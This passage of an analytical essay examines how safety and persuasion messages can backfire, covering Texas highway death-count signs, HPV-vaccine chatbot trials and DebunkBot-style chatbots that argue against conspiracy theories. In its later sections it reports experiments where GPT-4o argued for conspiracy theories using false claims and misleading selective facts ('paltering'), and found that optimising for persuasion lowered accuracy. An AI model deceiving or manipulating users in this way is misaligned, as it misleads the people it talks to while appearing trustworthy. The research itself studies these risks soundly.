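Their explanation is that the number distracts drivers. In an interview for Texas Public Radio's *TxDOT message designed to promote safety backfired according to study* (2022), Madsen recalled seeing his first death count on a highway in Illinois and trying to work out whether it covered only highways or every road in the state. A driver who is puzzling over the number or upset by it may react late when the car in front brakes.

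Several patterns in the data support this. The messages did more harm when the number was larger. Texas showed the previous year's total in January and restarted the count in February, and the estimated effect dropped by 11 percentage points between those two months. In February the messages appeared to reduce crashes by 3.6%, though the evidence for this is weak. The effect did not climb steadily through the rest of the year. Hall and Madsen tentatively attribute the break in the pattern during the summer months to school holidays and tourists.

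The harm was also greater on busy roads and roads with many lanes or junctions, where drivers already have a lot to attend to. On unusually simple roads, the messages seemed to help or make no difference. Multi-vehicle crashes rose by 1.61%, while single-vehicle crashes did not change detectably. A distracted driver is more likely to make a small mistake, such as drifting out of lane, than to drive off the road. Small mistakes matter most when other cars are close, and the people in those cars may never have looked at the sign.

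Hall and Madsen also considered other explanations:

| Alternative explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The message causes some crashes at first but makes people drive more safely later | Crashes did not fall below normal in the days after a campaign week, and the harm continued five years after the messages began |
| Any message on a sign distracts drivers | Alerts about missing people had no significant effect (a rise of 0.50%), and the harm from death counts depended on the number shown |
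| Some drivers slow down and others do not, and the uneven speeds cause crashes | The effect fades within a few minutes |
| Some drivers take more risks because they expect others to be careful | The effect fades within a few minutes |
| The count is lower than drivers expected, so they worry less | The effect fades quickly, and it lasted for years although the messages contained little new information |

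The researchers had no data on drivers' speeds, so they could not rule out uneven speeds or extra risk-taking. The effect faded quickly, but this is weak evidence against uneven speeds in particular, since a driver may slow down for only a minute after reading a sign.

### Doubts and findings from other states

TxDOT responded that there were "too many unknowns to draw any firm conclusions", including the assumptions about drivers' psychology. It said the real causes of road deaths were speeding, distraction, impaired driving and unworn seat belts. Madsen told Texas Public Radio he agreed that these mattered far more than the signs, and that he was claiming only that the signs added to the crashes. The department has a point about the psychology, but uncertainty about why crashes rose doesn't give us a reason to doubt the rise itself.

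Jerry Ullman, a traffic engineer who wrote a commentary on the study for *Science*, raised a more serious challenge. In the Michigan Department of Transportation's podcast episode *New research yields surprises on traffic safety messages* (2022), he praised the analysis but pointed out that it covered one state and that the result could still be due to chance or an unmeasured factor. Earlier research had also suggested that statistics do little to change drivers' attitudes, but this is a weak objection because a distracted driver can crash without any change in attitude. Chance is harder to dismiss, and Ullman wanted someone to repeat the study in another state. Hall and Madsen had written to all 28 states that posted death counts to offer further research, but Madsen told The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, in April 2022 that none had replied.

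Ullman also suspected that the amount of information mattered more than its content. Drivers read a sign in glances, over about eight seconds or less, and large numbers take effort to understand. Cardazzi (2021), in *Messaging and Driving*, found some support for this in Virginia, where he examined 352 signs between 2017 and 2020. General safety slogans had no significant effect on crashes compared with the usual messages. But there were more crashes in the 3 to 5 km after signs whose messages alternated between two or more screens, and traffic near those signs slowed by 2% to 4%.

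Cardazzi suggests that Virginia's slogans may have been less shocking than the death counts, and notes that he had less data than the Texas researchers. Most of his estimates for safety campaigns showed more crashes, but none was clearly different from zero. His results therefore don't contradict the Texas finding, though they suggest that a message can distract drivers without upsetting them. Reading effort alone does not easily explain the sharp drop from January to February in Texas, since a three-digit number is only slightly quicker to read than a four-digit one.

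Researchers at Michigan State University also found that safety messages had no significant effect on crash rates, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Avoid Using Safety-Related Message Content on Dynamic Message Signs* (2022). Michigan posted its death count on only one Wednesday a month, so any effect of that message would have been hard to detect.

The evidence that death counts caused crashes in Texas is fairly good, and the evidence that they did so by shocking people is moderate. Their effect elsewhere is uncertain. Texas has more road deaths than any other state, so its signs showed the largest numbers. Most of the harm came in the first few days of each campaign, so harm might be lower in a state that shows the count constantly, as Illinois did, and higher in one that shows it one day a week, as Colorado did.

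Texas stopped showing the counts in May 2021, almost a year before *Science* published the study. TxDOT did not give a reason. In January 2021, the Federal Highway Administration had told its state offices that sign messages should be simple, relevant and minimally distracting (Kehrli, 2021, *Official Ruling No. 2(09)-174 (I)*). In its national manual on road signs, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the agency now advises against displaying statistics in safety campaigns on electronic signs. This guidance is not binding, so states can still post death counts.

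### Choosing the moment

Madsen does not object to shocking people. He told the Michigan Department of Transportation that the road safety message which had affected him most was a wrecked car at a rest stop, displayed with the biography of the teenager who had died in it. He had already parked, so he could take it in and talk about it with his children before driving on. He compared the highway sign to flashing a warning at a factory worker while she is operating a dangerous machine, when she should be warned as she walks onto the factory floor.

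A chatbot could make the same mistake. Suppose a father asks a clinic's chatbot late at night how much fever medicine to give his daughter, and the reply opens with the number of unvaccinated children who died of measles that year. The number may be accurate and may persuade him to book a vaccination, but if it upsets him, he is more likely to misread the dose. A deployer that counted only bookings would record a success. Someone who contacts a chatbot during a panic attack or a family emergency may have even less attention to spare.

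This is an argument by analogy, since the Texas study concerned drivers. Someone reading a chat can usually stop and reread, but a driver at 70 miles per hour cannot, so the danger in chat is probably confined to urgent or demanding tasks. Unlike a road sign, a chatbot also receives the user's own words, which often show that it is a bad time for persuasion. The deployer can instruct it to answer the question about the dose and leave vaccination for another time. But the user's words will not always reveal their situation, since someone dictating a question to a phone may be driving.

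### How the harm stayed hidden

The messages had been running for about eight years when Hall and Madsen released their first results. No driver or police officer could have noticed a 1.36% rise in crashes, and someone who drifts into the next lane has little reason to blame a sign half a mile back. Officials and drivers believed the messages worked, so they had little reason to check.

Hall and Madsen estimate that the messages reduced crashes by 4.2% in the first three months of the campaign. If TxDOT had evaluated the messages only that autumn, it could have concluded that they were saving lives.

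Researchers could detect the harm only because Texas scheduled the messages around a committee's calendar, for reasons unrelated to research. A state that showed the count whenever a sign was free had no comparable weeks without it. A deployer that adds an emotional appeal to every conversation at once will have the same problem. If the chatbot makes the appeal only when users seem calm, a simple comparison will make the appeal look better than it is, because those conversations would have gone better anyway. Deployers can plan for a fair comparison by introducing the appeal in stages, but they also need enough data. Hall and Madsen had about 60 million hourly records, and a trial with a few hundred users would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one they found.

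## Chatbots that promote the HPV vaccine

Before anyone promoted vaccines with chatbots, an experiment with written messages gave health agencies reason to fear backfire. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) tested four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on 1,759 American parents. One message explained that the vaccine does not cause autism, another listed the dangers of the three diseases, a third told a mother's story of her baby's near-death from measles, and the fourth showed photographs of sick children. A control group read about the costs and benefits of feeding birds.

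None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child, and the autism correction made some of them less willing. The correction did reduce the belief that vaccines cause autism, so it would have looked like a success if the researchers had asked only about that. But among the third of parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, an estimated 45% were "very likely" to give a future child MMR after reading it, compared with 70% in the control group. The researchers suspect that these parents defended their attitudes by thinking of other objections. The story of the sick baby also backfired by making parents more likely to expect serious side effects from the vaccine.

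The drop from 70% to 45% depends on one survey question and roughly 120 parents in each group. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson's *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) looked for the same kind of harm in 380 British adults, using several questions for each outcome because single questions are less reliable. It repeated a different study, by Pluviano and colleagues, but its materials also included corrections of vaccine myths and pictures of sick children. No message increased false beliefs or hesitancy, immediately or a week later, even in the third of participants who were most wary of vaccines. However, that third contained only about 25 people per message, so the study could have missed a backfire confined to them.

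Nyhan and colleagues' result is a good reason to test vaccine messages on sceptical parents, but it is weak evidence that any particular message will do harm.

### Three minutes with a chatbot

HPV, the human papillomavirus, causes almost all cervical cancers. The World Health Organization recommends vaccinating girls aged 9 to 14, so the decision is largely up to parents.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Each had a child between 11 and 17 who had not received the HPV vaccine, or whose vaccination status was unknown. On average, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

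The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One received no message. Another read about 600 words of official health material from their own country, which stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. The other two chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The researchers instructed the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote long replies in its default style to one group, and was more conversational with the other, keeping each message to three sentences.

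The table compares each group's intentions with those of parents who received no message. The figures are effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The point values and 15-day results come from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

| Group | At once | After 15 days | After 45 days | Reported vaccinations |
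|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaflet | 0.53 (13.5 points) | 0.18 | 0.17 (5.9 points) | No increase |
| Chatbot, default style | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No increase |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | 0.11 | No clear effect | No increase |

Compared with no message, the default chatbot at first raised vaccination intention by about 12 points and the conversational one by about 8. The default chatbot did not clearly differ from the leaflet, while the conversational one did 5 points worse. By day 45, only the leaflet still had a detectable effect.

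"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* described the study's result more favorably, presenting chatbots as a possible solution because they were just as effective as traditional materials. This is accurate for the default chatbot straight after the conversation. A chatbot that matches a leaflet is useful to a health department that has no leaflet, but a department that already has one would be paying for a second tool that does the same job.

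It is not clear why the leaflet's effect lasted longer. Length alone doesn't seem to explain it, because the default chatbot wrote about 820 words to each parent, more than the leaflet contained, and its effect had faded by day 15. The conversational chatbot wrote about 370 words, so it may have conveyed less information than the leaflet.

Both chatbots argued with reluctant parents about their main objection, and neither backfired on average, which is reassuring given Nyhan and colleagues' result. However, fewer parents in the chatbot groups completed the session. If some left because they resented the argument, the averages would not reflect their reaction.

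### Other comparisons with written material

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger trial of 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, raised the intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised it by 8.0. For daughters, the figures were 7.7 and 5.5. Neither difference between the chatbot and the brochure was statistically significant.

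In an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, the chatbot did outperform a CDC brochure, by about four points. But parents had to spend only one minute on the brochure and spent an average of twelve with the chatbot, as Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, a preliminary report on their own trial. A chatbot can therefore outperform a brochure if the trial gives people little reason to read the brochure.

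AI sometimes persuades people more than reading a leaflet does. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. A chatbot and a single AI-written message each raised the intention to take a stool test by about 13 points, compared with 7.5 for a leaflet written by experts. Neither raised the intention to have a colonoscopy more than the leaflet did. The researchers found no clear difference between the chatbot and the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. Some of AI's advantage may therefore come from better writing, which a health department could print in a leaflet.

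### A trial in Chinese schools

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, got a much more favourable result. They worked with 180 classes in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province, and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15. None of the girls had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it. In this cluster trial, the researchers randomised whole classes rather than individual parents. Parents of classmates often share a chat group, so a link sent to only some of them would soon have reached the others.

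For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a chatbot built on GPT-4. It drew on a database of material from Chinese health authorities on safety, prices, common rumours, where to get the vaccine and how to book. Parents could talk to an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, or to a warmer "nurse" persona. The control classes received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

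After two weeks, 7.1% of the girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine or had an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of these were appointments, which parents reported themselves. The researchers found 17 vaccinations in official records for the chatbot group (1.3%) and one for the control group (0.1%).

The chatbot also led more parents to consult a professional about the vaccine (49.1%, compared with 17.6% in the control group). By the end, parents in the chatbot group also knew more about HPV and were better at recognising false rumours, but they were not more willing to vaccinate than they had been at the start. About three-quarters of parents were willing at the start, and the share fell by three or four percentage points in both groups.

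### Why the results differ

The two trials' results on vaccination itself conflict less than they seem to. In Hou and colleagues' trial in China, the chatbot raised the share of girls vaccinated by 1.2 percentage points. The same effect in Sehgal and colleagues' trial would have meant about four extra vaccinated children in each chatbot group of roughly 320, too few to distinguish from chance. Their longer follow-up gave parents more time to act, but their null result does not rule out an effect of that size.

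The length of use probably explains little. The Chinese parents had access for two weeks, but they typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the minimum in the other trial. The two weeks let them ask questions when it suited them. The trial's coordinators also sent the chatbot group a reminder with the link every four days, but sent the control group no such messages. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have raised interest in the vaccine.

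A more important difference is how willing the parents were at the start. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*, 61% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have had the vaccine, so a study of unvaccinated children will include many parents who have already put it off or decided against it. In the Chinese schools, fewer than 7% of the girls had received or booked the vaccine before the trial, although most parents were willing. A chatbot could help there by telling willing parents where to get the vaccine, whereas the chatbots in Sehgal and colleagues' trial mostly had to change people's minds. This would also explain how appointments in China could rise without parents becoming more willing.

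The vaccine's cost and scarcity could have either weakened or strengthened the chatbot's effect in the Chinese study. Parents in the study areas had to pay about $48 a dose for a Chinese vaccine or $183 for an imported one that protects against more types of HPV. Many preferred the imported vaccine, but it was scarce, and the wait was often six months or more. These obstacles probably stopped some parents from booking, so the chatbot might have had a larger effect without them. But they also gave parents practical questions that a chatbot could answer. Those questions matter less where schools offer the vaccine free, and Hou and colleagues warn that their result may not apply there. Because of the long wait, nobody yet knows how many of the 75 appointments in the chatbot group led to a vaccination.

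How parents encountered the chatbot also differed. In China, class teachers recruited them through letters and class chat groups. Leesa Lin, the senior author, said in DW's *Can chatting to AI increase vaccination rates?* (2025) that parents trusted the chatbot particularly when credible health institutions introduced it. Teachers also recruited the control group, so their involvement cannot explain the gap by itself, but it may have made parents more receptive to the chatbot.

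The parents in the other trial came from paid online panels. The researchers told them they would be talking to a neutral, non-judgemental AI but had instructed it to persuade them. A health department that described its chatbot this way could lose the public's trust when people found out.

However, official backing does not always help. In Kazakhstan, endorsements of a vaccine by the president, the Grand Mufti and the chief sanitary doctor each lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, according to *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*. Each endorsement used different wording, so the study cannot show whether people reacted to the messenger or the message.

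The trials also compared their chatbots with different alternatives. Hou and colleagues used usual care, so they could not show whether a simpler message would have done as well. The coordinators might have produced many of the same appointments by sending a plain web page with the same prices, clinics and booking instructions every four days. The Chinese trial is fairly good evidence that the chatbot and reminders together helped parents to act, but weak evidence that the conversation itself was responsible.

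### Replacing a leaflet that works

The risk is displacement, in which a new tool replaces an existing one that worked at least as well. Suppose a health department replaces its HPV page with a chatbot like the conversational one in Sehgal and colleagues' trial. It tests the chatbot against no message and finds that intention to vaccinate rises by 8 points. If the old page would have raised intention by 13 points, the change has backfired, leaving intention 5 points lower than if the department had kept the page, even though its own test shows a success.

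The immediate loss from the default chatbot would be mainly money. The University of Maryland has a $2.8 million federal grant to develop a personalised HPV chatbot, but that sum pays for research as well as software, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary health department would spend. A leaflet, however, already exists, and staff can check its whole text before publishing it, whereas they cannot check every answer a chatbot will give. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no incorrect information from four chatbots, but some answers were incomplete and some links were broken or irrelevant.

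The money could also go towards making vaccination easier. Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots increased reported vaccination in Sehgal and colleagues' trial, and the researchers suggest that parents may have lacked time, money or access to a paediatrician. A longer conversation cannot remove those obstacles, but a chatbot that books appointments might remove some of them. The Penn team hopes to test chatbots that can do this and also send reminders.

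### The case for chatbots

Parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial could not move on from the leaflet for three minutes, which gave it an advantage it would lack in ordinary life. Neil Sehgal, the first author, told Penn Engineering that he was unsure whether all hesitant parents would choose to spend that long on a CDC page. Parents spent longer with the chatbots than with the written material. If most people skim a leaflet but stay for a conversation, a chatbot could do more good in practice than the trial suggests. This remains uncertain because the trial also required a minimum time in the chatbot groups.

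A chatbot can also answer questions that a short leaflet has no room for. Parents in the Chinese trial asked nearly 17,000 questions. Almost nine in ten users asked about safety or side effects, and many asked whether their daughter was the right age, which vaccine to choose, what it cost or where to find it. A national leaflet can cover common safety worries, but not which local clinics have the vaccine in stock. A chatbot can provide that information only if someone keeps it up to date.

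An average may also hide people for whom a conversation works much better. In the trial with 7,368 Americans, the chatbot was more likely than the brochure to raise a person's intention by more than 30 points. The researchers looked for this only after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. Knowing who these people were would let a health department offer them the chatbot and everyone else the brochure.

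There is some evidence that chatbots reach people whom other methods miss. In rural parts of the Chinese trial, 6.5% of girls in the chatbot group received or booked the vaccine, compared with 0.7% in the control group. The control figure represents only three girls, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. In the bowel cancer trial, the chatbot worked better among people with less trust in the CDC, who may be reluctant to read its leaflets. That analysis was exploratory, and the researchers' preliminary report on the HPV trial had found no such pattern.

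A trial among South Asians in Hong Kong found a much larger effect. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports that about 68% of those offered the chatbot programme got a flu vaccination within three months of the programme ending, compared with 2% of the control group. An effect this large needs to be replicated before other health departments rely on it, but it suggests that a chatbot designed for a neglected group may achieve far more than a general one.

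Newer models might also do better than GPT-4o, which Sehgal and colleagues used in spring 2025. A stronger model may be more persuasive during the chat, but the leaflet's main advantage was that its effect lasted. Even the persuasive AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost most of its effect within months.

Many parents will consult a chatbot whatever their health department does. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) cites a poll finding that one in three American adults now seeks health advice from AI chatbots. In an informal test, Ross's research centre found that ChatGPT generally gave evidence-based answers about the measles vaccine and resisted requests to help a parent refuse it. For parents who already use chatbots, a department's own would have to improve on both the leaflet and ChatGPT's answers.

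## Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, two of the researchers behind the MMR experiment, had warned four years earlier, in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), that correcting a false political belief can strengthen it. They called this the backfire effect. The usual explanation, which they also later gave for the MMR result, is that people defend their attitudes by thinking of other objections. If the effect were common, a chatbot that argues with conspiracy believers would leave many of them more committed.

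The largest test of the idea was Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017). They showed more than 10,100 people misleading claims by American politicians, followed by corrections, across 52 issues. They chose polarised issues, where backfire should be easiest to find, and no correction triggered it. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

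Poynter (2016) reported that an early version of the study found one backfire among its first 36 issues, on the false belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. The backfire disappeared when Wood and Porter worded the same correction more simply. Other researchers, including Nyhan, have since looked for the effect and mostly failed to find it. The backfires they did report appeared only in subgroups, and the kind of subgroup varied from study to study, as one would expect if many of the backfires were due to chance.

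This is the best evidence that an AI that corrects people is unlikely to backfire. Factual corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, and anyone who predicts otherwise for a particular chatbot needs a specific reason.

However, these experiments tested beliefs about facts. The autism correction in the MMR experiment also made parents' beliefs more accurate, but it made some parents less willing to vaccinate. Wood and Porter corrected single statements by politicians, which many people don't feel strongly about, whereas a person may have read about a conspiracy theory for years.

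### How DebunkBot works

Many psychologists thought that evidence could do little to change conspiracy beliefs, because the beliefs satisfy needs such as feeling in control or unique. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposed that believers may not have seen good enough counterevidence. A committed believer often knows more about the theory than the person arguing against it. Different believers also rely on different evidence, so a general rebuttal may miss the points that convinced a particular person.

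Their chatbot, DebunkBot, ran on GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant first described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. The model condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then received the explanation, the rating and an instruction to persuade the person that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of messages, lasting about eight minutes on average, the participant rated the sentence again. The control group had the usual neutral chat, for example about cats and dogs, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

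The two main experiments included 2,190 believers in total. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The often-quoted 20% is a relative fall, so a belief that starts at 80 ends at 64. In the first experiment, 27% of those who talked to DebunkBot ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most people therefore still believed the theory, but with less confidence.

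The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that belief in the conspiracy theories had recovered. Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after one month.

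DebunkBot also slightly reduced belief, by about 3 points, in conspiracy theories the conversations had not covered. It worked less well on people who called their theory extremely important to their beliefs, but still reduced their belief in it by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4).

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of DebunkBot's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The chatbot did not detectably lower belief in these, but there were so few cases that the estimate is almost useless. Its interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

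The participants were again paid survey-takers, all of them American. Costello and his co-authors did not test people active in conspiracy groups, and they doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

### Evidence rather than rapport

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why DebunkBot works by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 conspiracy believers. The table shows how much belief fell in the main versions.

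| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original DebunkBot | 10.9 points |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Original DebunkBot, newer model | 14.6 |
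| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to emotion. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. When the researchers asked participants whose belief fell what had persuaded them, they mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic.

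The version that announced its purpose is the most relevant to reactance, since people warned that an AI will try to change their minds have an obvious reason to resist. Belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so announcing the purpose may still make the chatbot somewhat less persuasive. But the result gives deployers little reason to describe a persuading chatbot as neutral, as the researchers in the HPV trial did.

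A single message from DebunkBot had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%). For political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. The gap may be smaller for DebunkBot because its single message answered the reasons the person had just given for their belief. A health department could not print such a tailored message as a leaflet, but it could offer one without requiring a full conversation.

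DebunkBot also worked on people who had little trust in AI and on people whose friends and family shared the belief. It worked less well on those who said the counterarguments they had heard before were weak. The data cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for this. Stubborn people may call every counterargument weak, or hearing a poor rebuttal may make people harder to persuade later. If the second explanation is right, a bad debunking chatbot would do damage that a test given the same day would miss.

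### Theories about breaking news

An approach that depends on facts should work less well when few are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 about the second. Some talked to a debunking chatbot, some read a list of 15 facts from news organisations, and the rest chatted about cats and dogs.

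The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the chat about pets, and by about 6 compared with the list. The effect was roughly half as large as for established theories, but larger than one might expect given how little anybody knew. When facts about the Trump gunman were scarce, the chatbot more often stressed what was still unknown and advised people to wait for reliable sources.

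Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit carried over to later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But after a shooting at a Michigan church, those who had discussed Kirk's death with the chatbot were no less conspiratorial than the others (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4).

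In 34 of roughly 1,000 conversations about the Kirk assassination, the chatbot wrongly said that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before the event. Leaving out these conversations barely changed the immediate results, and only seven of them involved people the researchers counted as conspiracy believers. But the mistake would be especially damaging for a public body, because a person who suspects a cover-up and then hears an official chatbot deny a widely reported killing gains new evidence for the suspicion.

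Early explanations can also be wrong. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against a conspiracy theory before investigators had finished. They note that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies, and hope that debunking would fail in those cases, at least when evidence of the conspiracy is available, but that evidence may not be available in the first week. A deployer can reduce this risk by having the chatbot explain what is known and unknown without trying to rule out a theory.

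### Arguing for the conspiracy instead

The method behind DebunkBot promotes conspiracy theories almost as well as it debunks them. In experiments on this, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the first three experiments, which all used versions of GPT-4o. An AI fact-checker with web access rated the claims.

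| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. But an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and had no detectable effect on debunking.

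The instruction worked partly because the chatbot did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When the chatbot did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice called paltering. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, because each claim may be true.

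These experiments had no control group, so the figures are simple before-and-after changes. That is probably a minor problem, since control groups in the earlier DebunkBot trials barely changed. However, the participants started out undecided, so the results do not show how easily an AI could convert a firm sceptic.

Even a deployer with a good cause has reason to include an accuracy instruction, because it can be sincerely mistaken. Suppose a health agency has its chatbot tell people that a new virus does not spread through the air, and the agency is wrong. Without the instruction, the chatbot may invent support for the claim and persuade people of it about as well as it would persuade them of the truth. With the instruction, it may hedge or decline if it has access to the contrary evidence. The instruction did not detectably weaken debunking, so there is little reason to leave it out.

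User feedback would not reveal that a chatbot was promoting conspiracy theories instead of debunking them. Participants thought the chatbot that promoted conspiracies made stronger arguments, gave more new information and was less adversarial than the one that debunked them. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after they talked with the one promoting conspiracies.

Some of the results are reassuring. Debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. It also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. When a second chatbot told people that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims, their belief ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start. But people received that correction immediately, while they were still in the experiment. An agency that discovers an error after six months would have to find its users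 again and persuade them to come back.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The obvious way to improve a persuasive chatbot is to keep whatever persuades more people. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, suggest that this can make the chatbot less accurate.

In one test, the researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it scored highest. For the open models they tested, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from about 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

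That is a small loss, but other changes reduced accuracy more. Telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, yet it reduced the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16% across all the conditions they tested.

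The chatbots' persuasiveness does not seem to come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. Chatbots persuade largely by making many claims, so a model pushed to persuade probably runs short of true ones. A deployer may therefore be able to avoid much of the loss of accuracy by checking accuracy as well as persuasion.

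The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy also depends on the cause. DebunkBot had instructions to persuade, yet nearly all its checked claims were true. There is plenty of sound evidence against the idea that NASA faked the moon landings, so a chatbot can argue against it without inventing any. The evidence was less one-sided on many of the British political issues. A campaign to correct a well-studied myth probably faces only a mild trade-off. A charity that wants its chatbot to argue for a disputed policy should expect a worse one, which it will miss if it measures only how many people change their minds.

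### Judging the news without help

A chatbot that corrects a false belief may leave people worse at spotting later falsehoods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) looked for this side effect over a month, using a chatbot modelled on DebunkBot to discuss news rather than conspiracy theories.

Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with the chatbot, which steered them towards the right answers. Finally, they judged new headlines alone. Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot's help, but accuracy on the new headlines fell by 15.3 percentage points between week 0 and week 4. Almost all of the decline came from fake headlines that people judged to be real.

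The researchers describe this as dependence on AI, but there are other possible explanations. They had no group that did the same task for a month without a chatbot, so the decline might have happened anyway. The final headlines came at the end of a session lasting about 40 minutes, when people may have been bored or tired, and the researchers mention fatigue. Some sets of headlines may also have been harder than others. Of the 105 people who began the study, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for inattention, leaving 67 in the analysis. With only four new headlines per person at each stage, one extra mistake lowers someone's score by 25 points.

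The headlines at the start of each session are a better test of whether the chatbot did lasting harm to people's judgement, because people judged them before getting any help that day. Accuracy on these headlines was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is compatible with no change.

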